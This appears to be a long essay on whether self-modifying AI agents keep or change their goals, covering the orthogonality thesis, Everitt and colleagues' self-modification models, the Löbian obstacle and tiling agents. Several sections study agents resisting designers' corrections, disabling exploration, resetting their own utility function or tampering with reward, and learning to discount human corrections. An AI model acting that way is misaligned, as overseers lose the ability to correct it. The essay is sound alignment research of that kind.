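It is less clear that a paperclip maximiser could lose its goal in this way. The believer's goal depended on a claim that she learned was false. Paperclips exist, and a machine that simply wants more of them may not be assuming anything that further study could refute. To reject its goal as pointless, it would need some other standard to judge the goal by. Totschnig's account, as described in Dennis's *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), is that a system's values control how it changes its goals. But if those values can overrule its final goal, they seem to be what it ultimately cares about, and a defender of the finality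 argument can ask why it would change them.

The Ethics Blog (2022) credits Totschnig with showing that the usual scenarios project today's specialised systems onto a future general intelligence. It adds that he himself seems to project people's picture of themselves as creatures who examine their own goals critically.

Totschnig's argument about meaning is stronger. Designers can't fully predict how a system that learns will come to understand their instructions, even if it never chooses a new goal. He thinks that, for practical purposes, such a system already sets its own goals. That is an overstatement, because an agent working out what counts as a paperclip still cares about paperclips. But this would hardly reassure a designer who meant something else by the word.

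### Intelligence and goals

Totschnig and his opponents disagree about how much a mind's goals depend on its understanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means something like skill at achieving goals with limited knowledge and resources, so it doesn't include wisdom about which goals to have.

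Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak version of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. In the weak version, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. In the strong version, combining intelligence with a goal also adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If a goal requires an agent to solve very hard equations, for example, the difficulty comes from the equations and not from combining the goal with intelligence.

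The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She offers several intuitive arguments and doesn't claim that any of them is rigorous.

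Calculating expected utilities exactly is too hard for any agent in a complicated world, so an unintelligent agent's preferences will usually be far from coherent. Taylor expects very intelligent agents to come closer, because incoherent preferences can be exploited by money pumps. Her case for this is weaker than she assumes if careful agents can leave some options unranked without loss. Coherence also doesn't determine what an agent wants, but Taylor notes in reply to a comment that some values require a certain amount of intelligence. Animals that can't do mathematics, for example, don't value mathematical elegance.

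Another argument is that a change in beliefs can stand in for a change in values. Suppose two cyclists are deciding whether to take a coat.

| | Chance of rain | Utility of taking the coat | Utility of leaving it | Expected utility: taking it / leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cyclist | 1/2 | 4 if it rains, 3 if not | 0 if it rains, 5 if not | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| Second cyclist | 2/3 | 2 if it rains, 3 if not | 0 if it rains, 5 if not | 2.33 / 1.67 |

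The second cyclist gives twice as much weight to rain and cares half as much about anything that happens in it. Her expected utilities are always two thirds of the first cyclist's, so they will make the same choices about coats and anything else that depends on the weather. They will still agree after both watch the sky and adjust their estimates correctly. Nobody can tell from their choices whether they differ in values as well as beliefs.

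Taylor infers that if intelligence affects beliefs, it probably affects values too. But the table shows only that an agent's starting beliefs and its utilities are interchangeable, and both could still stay fixed while the agent learns. Taylor anticipates this objection and considers the inference weaker than the argument about coherence.

Her answer draws on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It simulates a betting market in which programs trade on the statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and the probabilities they end up with can depend on how the algorithm starts. Yet the algorithm keeps revising even these probabilities to fit the rest. If an agent represented the utilities of outcomes in the same way, further thought would keep changing them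 without forcing them to one particular answer, which is what Taylor means by oblique.

A designer could respond by keeping the utility function somewhere the market can't change it. Taylor thinks such simple divisions tend to fail, because a powerful search through possible programs may find one that has aims of its own and takes over the system. AI researchers call such programs optimization daemons. Her examples are mostly thought experiments about idealised algorithms, so they show a possible design fault more than a general law about minds.

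Taylor also argues from ontological crises. If agents state their values in the terms of their world models, and better models use different terms, then values will change with intelligence. A paperclip is a natural category for a mind at about the human level, but it may look arbitrary to one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Translation would be easy if each new ontology only added detail to the old one. But changes in physics haven't been like that, and translation then requires what Taylor calls a warp of the old concepts. An agent could measure how much each possible translation warps its concepts and choose the one that warps them least, as de Blanc's robot does with its divergences. Taylor replies that the choice of measure seems to be another preference, rather than something rationality can decide.

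She also points out that people who think more about ethics tend to notice symmetries. A man who cares about his neighbour's pain may come to see no difference between that pain and a stranger's, and start caring about both. Taylor finds it hard to separate discovering what one valued all along from changing one's values, particularly in human brains, where language and reflection help form the values that people act on.

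A commenter replied that the weak thesis still holds despite all this. For any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality, some path of learning should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that function. The commenter thought only Taylor's argument about daemons threatened this claim, and that an intelligent agent could design defences against daemons.

This seems correct as far as it goes. The weak thesis is only that such agents are possible, while most of Taylor's arguments concern which combinations of intelligence and values are natural or likely. But the reply is a partial concession, because requiring an ontology that matches reality excludes goals that depend on phlogiston or a nonexistent god, and a less intelligent agent can certainly have such goals.

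Taylor guesses, very roughly, that values are about three degrees away from depending entirely on intelligence, while the commenter suspects 60. Nobody has defined the angle, as Taylor admits, so the figures mainly show how differently the two read the same arguments. Both views allow for highly intelligent agents with conflicting values. But Taylor thinks an agent with a good enough world model may not keep the values it started with.

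### What fully rational agents would want

Philosophers were debating convergence between agents before the orthogonality thesis had a name. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith claimed that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He meant agents who have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, reason correctly, aren't depressed or apathetic, and try to make their desires fit together. He also claimed that nobody has a reason to do anything unless this convergence would occur.

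Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith supports neither claim adequately. Tastes are an obvious difficulty, since one fully informed person may like chocolate ice cream best and another vanilla, without either being mistaken. Smith treated tastes as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine. Two people with different tastes can therefore share the desire to drink whatever they like.

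Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but he is willing to eat it in a situation where he likes it. He opposes cruelty, however, and wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. For Smith's agents to converge, they would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree about all the ideals. These include personal ideals that have little to do with morality. For example, one person wants to dress fashionably even when she doesn't feel like it, while another regards clothes as a matter of taste. Sobel sees no reason to think that more facts and better reasoning would remove this difference.

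Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has resolved disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that people have often reached agreement through force, religious authority or bad arguments, or because they shared a moral vocabulary from the start. Smith needed cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. Even those cases would be evidence only about human beings, while his claim was about every possible rational agent.

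Sobel also rejects the idea that reasons depend on convergence. If they did, discovering that rational agents disagree would leave a person with no reason to avoid pain. He thinks her dislike of pain is enough to give her a reason to avoid it.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now agrees that his defence of convergence failed, because of a problem he credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. He illustrates it with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together, taking the other's arguments into account. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, roughly someone who thinks that right actions follow principles people could justify to one another. If both are ideal reasoners, then ideal reasoners don't converge. To show that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, Smith would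 have to identify the faulty premise she started from, and he can't do that without assuming which of their conclusions is correct.

In Ngo's terms, both philosophers have systematized their values. They had the same evidence and much the same intuitions, and each found a broad principle that made sense of them. They still disagreed, although both wanted simplicity and coherence.

### The man who doesn't mind future Tuesdays

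If rational agents can disagree, some could have very strange values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares in the usual way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be real and that he will feel it. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational.

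The philosopher Sharon Street disagrees in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics and argues that what matters to someone depends on the values they start with. If the man's preferences fit together and he isn't mistaken about any fact, learning more will not correct him.

Whether his preferences fit together depends on whether they change on Tuesday. On one reading of the example, they change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting the operation he booked. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's observation that his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war. On Monday he has a reason to make sure he can't back out on Tuesday, when he will have a reason to cancel. He might well want to change himself, but on Monday he would rather change his Tuesday self, and on Tuesday his Monday self.

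Suppose instead that he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. His preferences no longer conflict, and it is hard to see what self-knowledge would correct. Some would doubt that a sensation he doesn't mind is really pain. If they are right, the oddity is in his nervous system rather than his preferences. Street's general point doesn't depend on this example, though, because a paperclip maximiser can be just as coherent and well informed.

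Smith has a new argument that such agents are less than ideal. He starts by defining an agent as something that forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. Agents can do this well or badly, just as a parasite can be better or worse at living off its host. In Smith's view, the best agents do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were different.

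An agent's later self or other agents can stop it from learning and getting what it wants. The man with conflicting desires about Tuesdays shows how a later self can do this. Smith argues that an agent would be safer if it wanted two things for their own sake: that all agents have the ability to learn and to get what they want, and that it not interfere with anyone's use of that ability. It would be safest if everyone else wanted these things too. He concludes that all ideal agents have these two desires. Their other desires can differ, so this convergence is much more limited than the one he claimed in 1994.

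One objection is that a powerful agent could instead protect itself by guarding its own abilities and dominating everyone else. Smith accepts that this works while the agent remains more powerful, but replies that its success is fragile, because others could stop it in slightly different circumstances. A paperclip maximiser might reasonably accept that risk, though, since wanting everyone to get what they want would leave it with fewer paperclips.

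It could also ask why it should care about being an ideal agent, as Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent at all. To use Smith's comparison with parasites, a tapeworm that goes easy on its host is a poor parasite, but that doesn't give it a reason to do better. Even if Smith is right that anyone without these two desires is open to criticism, it doesn't follow that agents acquire them as they learn more. An agent could fully understand the criticism and not be moved by it. Bargaining or threats might still lead it to cooperate with agents that want other things, but it wouldn't have to find their values any more convincing.

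## Why a coherent agent would keep its utility function, and what it needs to succeed

Even if no argument can persuade a paperclip maximiser to change its values, it might still change them by rewriting its own program. Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill shows why it would normally choose not to.

Gandhi turns down the pill that would make him want to kill, because he objects now to the deaths that would follow. He can believe that he would be perfectly happy as a murderer and grateful for the pill, and still refuse it, because he cares about how many people die and his gratitude wouldn't prevent any of those deaths.

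With small changes to the story, he would take the pill. If it is mislabeled as aspirin, he will take it for a headache. If he only wants to feel satisfied with the world, he will take a pill that makes him satisfied with murder, because it works as well as peace and is easier to get. His refusal therefore depends on what he knows and how he judges the future, and an artificial agent could differ from him in either respect.

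### Three ways of valuing the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this reasoning. At each step t, the agent has a utility function uₜ and a policy πₜ, a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Along with an ordinary action, it chooses its next utility function uₜ₊₁, and therefore the policy πₜ₊₁ that it will follow. It can keep its current utility function by choosing it again. Learning from experience doesn't count as a change of policy, because a single policy can already specify different actions after different experiences.

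Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies later utilities by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so with γ at 0.9, tomorrow counts 90 per cent as much as today. Let h be the history so far, a an action, and h′ the history once the agent has acted and observed the result. Q is the value of the action, V is the value of everything after it, and E is an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

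- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′; πₜ)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′; πₜ)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′; πₜ₊₁)]

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have chosen by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both score the whole future by the utility function they have now. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep choosing as it does now, while the realistic agent works out what it will choose after its utility function changes.

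Suppose a machine makes paperclips. Each day it can run its press, which has a utility of 0.8 because the press works at 80 per cent of the ideal rate, or leave it idle, which has a utility of 0. On the first day it runs the press and decides whether to replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every outcome. After the replacement, it would be indifferent between running the press and leaving it idle, so suppose it would leave it idle. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a utility of c every day is worth c/(1 − γ), or 10c.

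| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of swapping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps |

The hedonistic machine expects to score 1 every day by its new standard. Foreseeing that the press will sit idle wouldn't stop it, because an idle press also scores 1. The ignorant machine thinks it will run the press whichever function it has, so it is indifferent between them. The realistic machine counts 0.8 for the first day and nothing after that, because it foresees the idle press and still wants paperclips.

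A programmer trying to build a machine that wants paperclips could accidentally build a hedonistic one, which arguably never wanted paperclips, only satisfaction. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose system that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Its designers expect it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command resetting its utility function to 1. If it is hedonistic, it will use the command, and afterwards it may care only about preventing anyone from changing the function back.

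### What the theorems require

Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that gives a 1 is an optimal policy, because it achieves the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). They also prove that for an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in one self-modification have exactly the same value, so the agent might wreck its own circuits by accident without expecting any loss.

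The theorem about realistic agents is the formal version of goal preservation. If the agent's first policy π₁ is optimal, then in every situation h that it actually reaches, its later policy does as well by the original utility function as the first policy would have done:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, adopting that policy would lower the expected value of its current action. Keeping its present policy would avoid the loss, so an agent that always takes the best option rejects the new one. Any policy it does adopt is therefore optimal by the original standard, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

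The machine could still make harmless changes, such as replacing its program with a faster one that makes the same choices. It could even adopt a policy that would behave terribly in situations it will never get into.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved that an agent won't replace its policy if it makes changes only for a strict improvement. He also quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber's matching 2009 conclusion about the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant paperclip machine values both options at 8, so a rule against changing without a gain would keep it as it is. The newer theorem holds without that rule, because a realistic agent can break ties in any way without doing harm.

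Goal preservation therefore needs three conditions:

1. The agent judges futures by its present utility function.
2. It predicts how a change would alter its later behaviour.
3. Its present utility function does not itself favour the change.

The hedonistic machine fails the first condition, and the ignorant machine fails the second. Everitt and colleagues assume the third by using utility functions that don't depend on whether the agent has modified itself. Some utility functions do assign higher utility to being replaced, and these need separate treatment.

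The model also assumes that changes to the agent don't directly affect what it observes next, which isn't true of bribes. Suppose a rival offers to run the press at 90 per cent of the ideal rate for ever if the machine gives up its goal. The machine would get 0.8 today and 0.9 a day from tomorrow, which is worth 8.9 by its present utility function. Keeping its goal is worth only 8. A realistic machine would accept, because it protects its utility function only because doing so usually leads to more paperclips.

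Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because a realistic agent is defined as one that maximises it. Coherence doesn't settle whether an agent will be realistic. The four axioms constrain an agent's preferences at one time, but they don't determine whether it should judge next year by this year's preferences or by next year's. The hedonistic machine, for example, has a valid utility function every day. Step 3 of the argument, that the agent judges changes by its current preferences, is therefore a separate assumption about how the agent works.

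An agent that meets all three conditions may still not do what its designers intended. A realistic version of the chess system would leave its utility function alone, because it foresees that a contented successor would play worse. But if its utility function depends on the reward it receives, the system might tamper with the chess program so that every game counts as a win. The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the observations that feed into it.

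If the designers got the utility function slightly wrong, a realistic agent will also resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent would prefer to rewrite itself so that it stopped learning. Everitt and colleagues add that it may remove any tendency to explore that its designers gave it, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

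### Wanting stability and having it

Arbital's article on the Gandhi example distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. An agent will want them if it chooses actions for their consequences and understands how its own code affects the world. To have them, it must also be skilled at self-modification, or cautious enough not to modify itself until it is. An agent may not know of any improvement that is sure to preserve its preferences, though it would use one if it knew of it.

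An agent may need considerable skill to preserve its goal when it rewrites itself. If each rewrite has one chance in a million of damaging the goal, and the agent rewrites itself a million times, the chance that at least one rewrite does damage is about 63 per cent. Everitt's agents avoid this problem because they know exactly what each change will do and always choose the best option. Real systems aren't guaranteed to do either, and language models can drift from a goal without rewriting themselves.

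In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model to work out how much an agent can lose through each of four flaws. The flaws have very different effects. In the table, t is the day number. The examples assume a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the largest possible value 10, except in the last row, where the correct factor is 0.95 and the largest possible value is 20.

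| Flaw | Bound on the loss | Example | Does it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best by up to ε | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | With ε at 0.1, about 1 on day 23 and all 10 by day 45 | Yes, exponentially |
| Utilities are wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | With ε at 0.01, 0.2 | No |
| Predicted probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | With ε at 0.01, about 1.65 | No |
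| The agent discounts the future too heavily | Depends on both discount factors | With 0.9 in place of 0.95, about 8.5 out of 20 | No |

The last three flaws concern what the agent knows or values. An agent with one of them still makes the best choice according to its own slightly mistaken beliefs or values, so the theorem about realistic agents applies to it. It refuses changes that look bad to it, and its mistakes stay the same. They can be harmful, as the last row shows, but the harm doesn't increase as the agent keeps rewriting itself.

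An agent that chooses imperfectly may not keep its utility function. Suppose the paperclip machine accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best, which is worth 8. It could then accept a plan to run the press for 42 days and then become a machine that never makes another paperclip. Discounted to the first day, the lost output is worth 8 × 0.9⁴², or a little under 0.1, so the plan is acceptable. But on day 43, someone who still wants paperclips has lost everything the machine could have produced from then on.

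A machine with the same flaw that couldn't rewrite itself would have to choose again every morning, and it would never fall more than 0.1 short of the best by the standard it had that morning. This check doesn't constrain the self-modifying machine, because on day 43 it no longer has the standard it would fail to meet.

Discounting allows the loss to grow. If the machine valued each day only half as much as the day before, and its choices fell short by the same proportion, the permanent shutdown could begin on day 8. Without discounting and with a fixed end date, the same reasoning would cap the expected loss at ε on every day. Someone who really cares so little about the distant future would consider the loss tiny. Tětek and colleagues worry about designers who care about the long term but discount the future to make the calculations manageable.

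Tětek and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent could deteriorate this fast in the worst case, not that a typical one would. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself and that nobody can correct it. They wonder whether an agent that knew it was error-prone would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, knowing this needn't help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

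### Trusting a successor that reasons as well as you do

Even if the machine chooses perfectly, it can't foresee everything that a successor worth building would do. In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares start from the principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's every move would already be as smart as the successor. An agent must therefore judge such a successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual theory of expected utility can't represent this kind of judgment, because it requires the agent to work through the successor's actions one by one, as Everitt's realistic agent does.

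Formal proof offers a way to reason about all of the successor's actions at once. Suppose machine A reasons in a mathematical theory T and acts only when T proves that an action is good, meaning that it will lead to more paperclips. A wants to build B, which is faster but uses the same theory and the same rule. A would like to argue as follows:

1. B will do an action only if T proves that the action is good.
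2. If T proves that an action is good, then it is good.
3. So everything B does will be good.

A can establish the first line by reading B's program. A already relies on T for all its own decisions, but to establish the second line it needs a proof in T that covers every action B might take. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks such a proof.

Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Under the theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove the second line for the action of melting down the factory only if it proves outright that melting down the factory is good. If T proved the second line for every action, it would prove that every action is good. Since it presumably also proves that some actions are bad, it would be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything.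 Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The proof of the theorem is short. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Kurt Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "□S → φ".
2. T can therefore show that if □S, then □(□S → φ). It can also show that if □S, then □□S, because anyone can check a proof mechanically. Together these give □φ.
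3. So T proves □S → □φ. By the supposition, it also proves □S → φ.
4. That last statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can verify the proof it has just given, so T proves □S.
6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's famous result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The same obstacle arises when an agent rewrites itself instead of building a new machine. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent planning such a rewrite can't affirm that even its current reasoning is sound. The paper finds the problem much easier if B may only think and A keeps control of all actions, because A then has to assess B's particular conclusions rather than approve in advance whatever B might conclude. But under this arrangement A can't hand control of the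 factory over to B.

The obstacle also affects agents that do not reason by mathematical proof. Löb's argument needs a few rules about □, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief supply them when □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". These logics, which economists and computer scientists use as the foundation of many models of agents, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem while keeping a recognisable account of human knowledge and belief.

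### Partial ways past the obstacle

A can trust a successor with a weaker theory. Suppose A's theory is T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. A can then approve of a successor that uses plain T. But this successor lacks the axiom, so it can't approve of another that uses T. If A starts with five such axioms, each covering T and the axioms before it, it can have five generations of descendants, each with one axiom fewer. The fifth has only T, so it can't approve of a successor of its own.

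Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent tiles if it can approve of successors that use the same kind of reasoning, and they can approve of their own successors in turn, like repeating tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains trust as a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to extend the sequence of agents indefinitely, but only by using special axioms, whose drawbacks they describe. They presented the work as a first step.

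Trusting a successor too much is also dangerous. Yudkowsky described an agent that wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't mind when. If the agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it doesn't need to press it today. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. A satisfactory solution has to let agents trust their successors without letting them put off a task forever.

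Probabilities soften the obstacle. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that an assignment of probabilities P to mathematical sentences, including sentences about P itself, can satisfy the following rule for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

An agent with these probabilities would be certain about its own degrees of belief to any number of decimal places, though never exactly. That margin of error is enough to avoid the paradoxes that arise when a theory describes its own truths. But the proof shows only that such probabilities exist, and gives no way to compute them.

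Logical induction, the betting-market algorithm that Taylor uses in her argument about values, is computable but takes an impractical amount of computing power. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that it comes to trust its own later beliefs. On the supposition that it will give a claim a probability above 80 per cent tomorrow, it gives the claim a probability of roughly 80 per cent or more today. This is close to what A wanted from its second line, except that it provides confidence rather than proof. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and it covers only the algorithm's trust in its own future beliefs. A successor might use a different algorithm, and the machine would also have to trust the successor's actions.

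Researchers are still working on trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project that models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another. The project then looks for the conditions under which the human inductor should trust the AI one.

It isn't clear how much the obstacle matters for systems people might build. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, one commenter suggests keeping part of the system fixed. If a system's learning rule never changes, what it has learned can still become very powerful, and nobody has to prove anything about a replacement rule. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't be enough for a system that improves every part of itself all the way to superintelligence.

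Fallenstein and Soares also thought it unlikely that real agents would act only on formal proofs. They used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. People trust their own future judgement without proving anything about it, and a machine could similarly rely on tests and a track record. The obstacle rules out the most straightforward version of Yudkowsky's "guaranteed self-improvement", in which each version of a system proves that an equally strong successor will always reason correctly. A system could still keep its goal through any number of rewrites, but each rewrite would carry a small risk, and the risks would add up.

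### Changes that damage the ability to learn

An agent that relies on tests and a track record must be able to learn from them, but rewriting itself can weaken that ability. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls this a utility-learning tension.

Suppose the paperclip machine has records of twenty wires and has to predict from a wire's thickness whether it will snap. Its first rule is that wires below a certain thickness will snap. It then considers more flexible rules, in which the prediction can switch back and forth several times as the thickness increases. Allowing each extra switch lets it fit the records at least as well. If the twenty wires all have different thicknesses, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any pattern of results, even one produced by coin tosses, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that the rule will predict the twenty-first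 wire correctly.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. It is 1 for the cut-offs and 20 for polynomials of up to degree 19. The main theorem of *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* is about the family of all rules that an agent could reach by rewriting itself. For any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to learn from, whatever their source, if and only if this family's VC dimension is finite. If the machine can always add another switch, the VC dimension is infinite, so no fixed number is enough in every case.

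The paper suggests accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The new rule must beat the old one by a set margin on data the agent kept aside, and it must belong to a family of rules whose flexibility has a limit fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least a set amount. If the machine starts out misjudging 30 per cent of wires, the best rule in the family misjudges 10 per cent, and each change must reduce the error by at least two percentage points, the machine can make at most ten changes.

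An agent that can rewrite itself might also rewrite the gates. The paper proposes making the gates unalterable, having someone else enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit. The last option creates a regress, which the paper doesn't claim to have solved. The regress resembles the difficulty an agent has in proving that its successor will prove only true things.

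The tension would not affect the "realistic" agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, since it would foresee the damage and refuse the change. It affects agents that judge a change by limited evidence, as any real agent must. The paper's result that an agent will destroy its ability to learn also depends on a strong assumption that the agent's utility function directly rewards flexibility. Without this reward, the agent may add flexibility but has no built-in reason to keep adding it.

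None of this concerns what the agent wants, since a machine could get worse at making paperclips and still want them. But the second of the three conditions is that the agent knows what a change would do to its later behaviour, and that requires accurate predictions. If it can no longer learn from experience, it may eventually misjudge the effect of a change and so approve one that alters its goal.

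*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, argues that the damage could also make an agent impossible to correct. It describes an agent that learns both from success at its task and from human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its score, the agent may gradually give them less weight. It keeps improving at its task and behaves well on familiar tests, but a correction that would once have changed its behaviour now has almost no effect. The paper supports this with theory and a small study on artificial data, and doesn't claim to have observed the effect in deployed systems.

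Such an agent could keep the same utility function for years because nothing anyone tells it makes a difference any more. Its goal would be stable without the agent trying to preserve it, or even having considered it. Everitt's realistic agent, by contrast, resists correction because it foresees that adopting a different goal would make its present one less likely to be achieved.

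## Utility functions that do not survive self-reflection

A paperclip maximiser normally keeps its utility function because a successor with different values would make fewer paperclips. But some utility functions rank futures higher if the agent no longer has those functions. An agent with such a function will replace it because, like the paperclip maximiser, it judges the change by its present values.

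### A goal of having no goal

The simplest example, from Omohundro's 2008 talk, is an agent whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function is zero. Suppose the agent expects to run for another T days and can rewrite its own memory. If it replaces its utility function on day t with one that assigns 0 to everything, its utility is T − t. With T at 1,000, its options include the following.

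| What the machine does | Utility by its present function |
|---|---|
| Keeps its utility function | 0 |
| Overwrites it on day 500 | 500 |
| Overwrites it at once | 1,000 |

The machine should immediately erase its goal by writing a zero, even though its preferences are coherent. It ranks gambles by the average number of days they give it, so it prefers a certain 400 days to an even chance of 700 days or none. After the change it is indifferent between all outcomes, which also satisfies the four axioms, so it remains coherent but loses its original goal.

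A careful machine would wait a little before changing its utility function. Its indifferent successor would have no reason to restore the old function or to guard the new one. If the successor or an engineer has a 1 per cent chance each day of changing the stored function, the zero function will last only about 100 days on average. The machine does better to spend ten days making its memory impossible to alter and then get 990 days with the zero function, so it works to preserve a utility function that it doesn't have yet.

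Omohundro thought this a very obscure utility function, and probably not one that anybody would want to build into a system.

### Storage and revenge

Omohundro gave two other cases, and he traced all three to the utility function's physical existence. It takes up space, for example. Suppose the paperclip machine's function includes a long section on rare alloys, stored in memory that could otherwise help to make 1,000 more clips. The section has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever mattering, and would be worth a million clips if it did. Its expected value is only 100 clips, so the machine should delete it. If the machine later has to choose between those alloys, it will use different values from the ones it started with.

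Other agents may also be able to see the machine's utility function. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with pointing out that an agent can deter attacks by coming to value retaliation. Suppose a raider can steal 100 clips from the machine. The machine could respond by wrecking the raider's lorry, but it would lose another 40 clips by doing so. This wouldn't bring the stolen clips back, so the machine won't do it, and a raider who knows this will steal them.

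If the machine gives itself a strong enough taste for revenge and shows the raider the change, the raider stays away. By its original utility function, the machine has saved 100 clips. But if the raider doesn't believe it and steals anyway, the machine will lose 140 clips, because it now wants to wreck the lorry. The change is worth making if the chance that the raider steals anyway is below 100/140, or about 71 per cent. Omohundro noted that the other side has to believe what it sees, which complicates the strategy.

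### Goals about what kind of agent to be

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a list of exceptions that overlaps with Omohundro's. Both include the resources needed to store a utility function, and Bostrom broadens the case of revenge into what he calls social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let them verify the change. Other agents may also have preferences about its goals, and it can have reasons to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

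The last item is a preference about one's own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. Unlike the machine that wants a zero, this agent is trying to reach values that it might then keep.

People often accept changes in their values. Someone who isn't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may want to become someone who cares about another individual for that individual's own sake, or may want the experience and social role of a parent and accept the new values that come with it.

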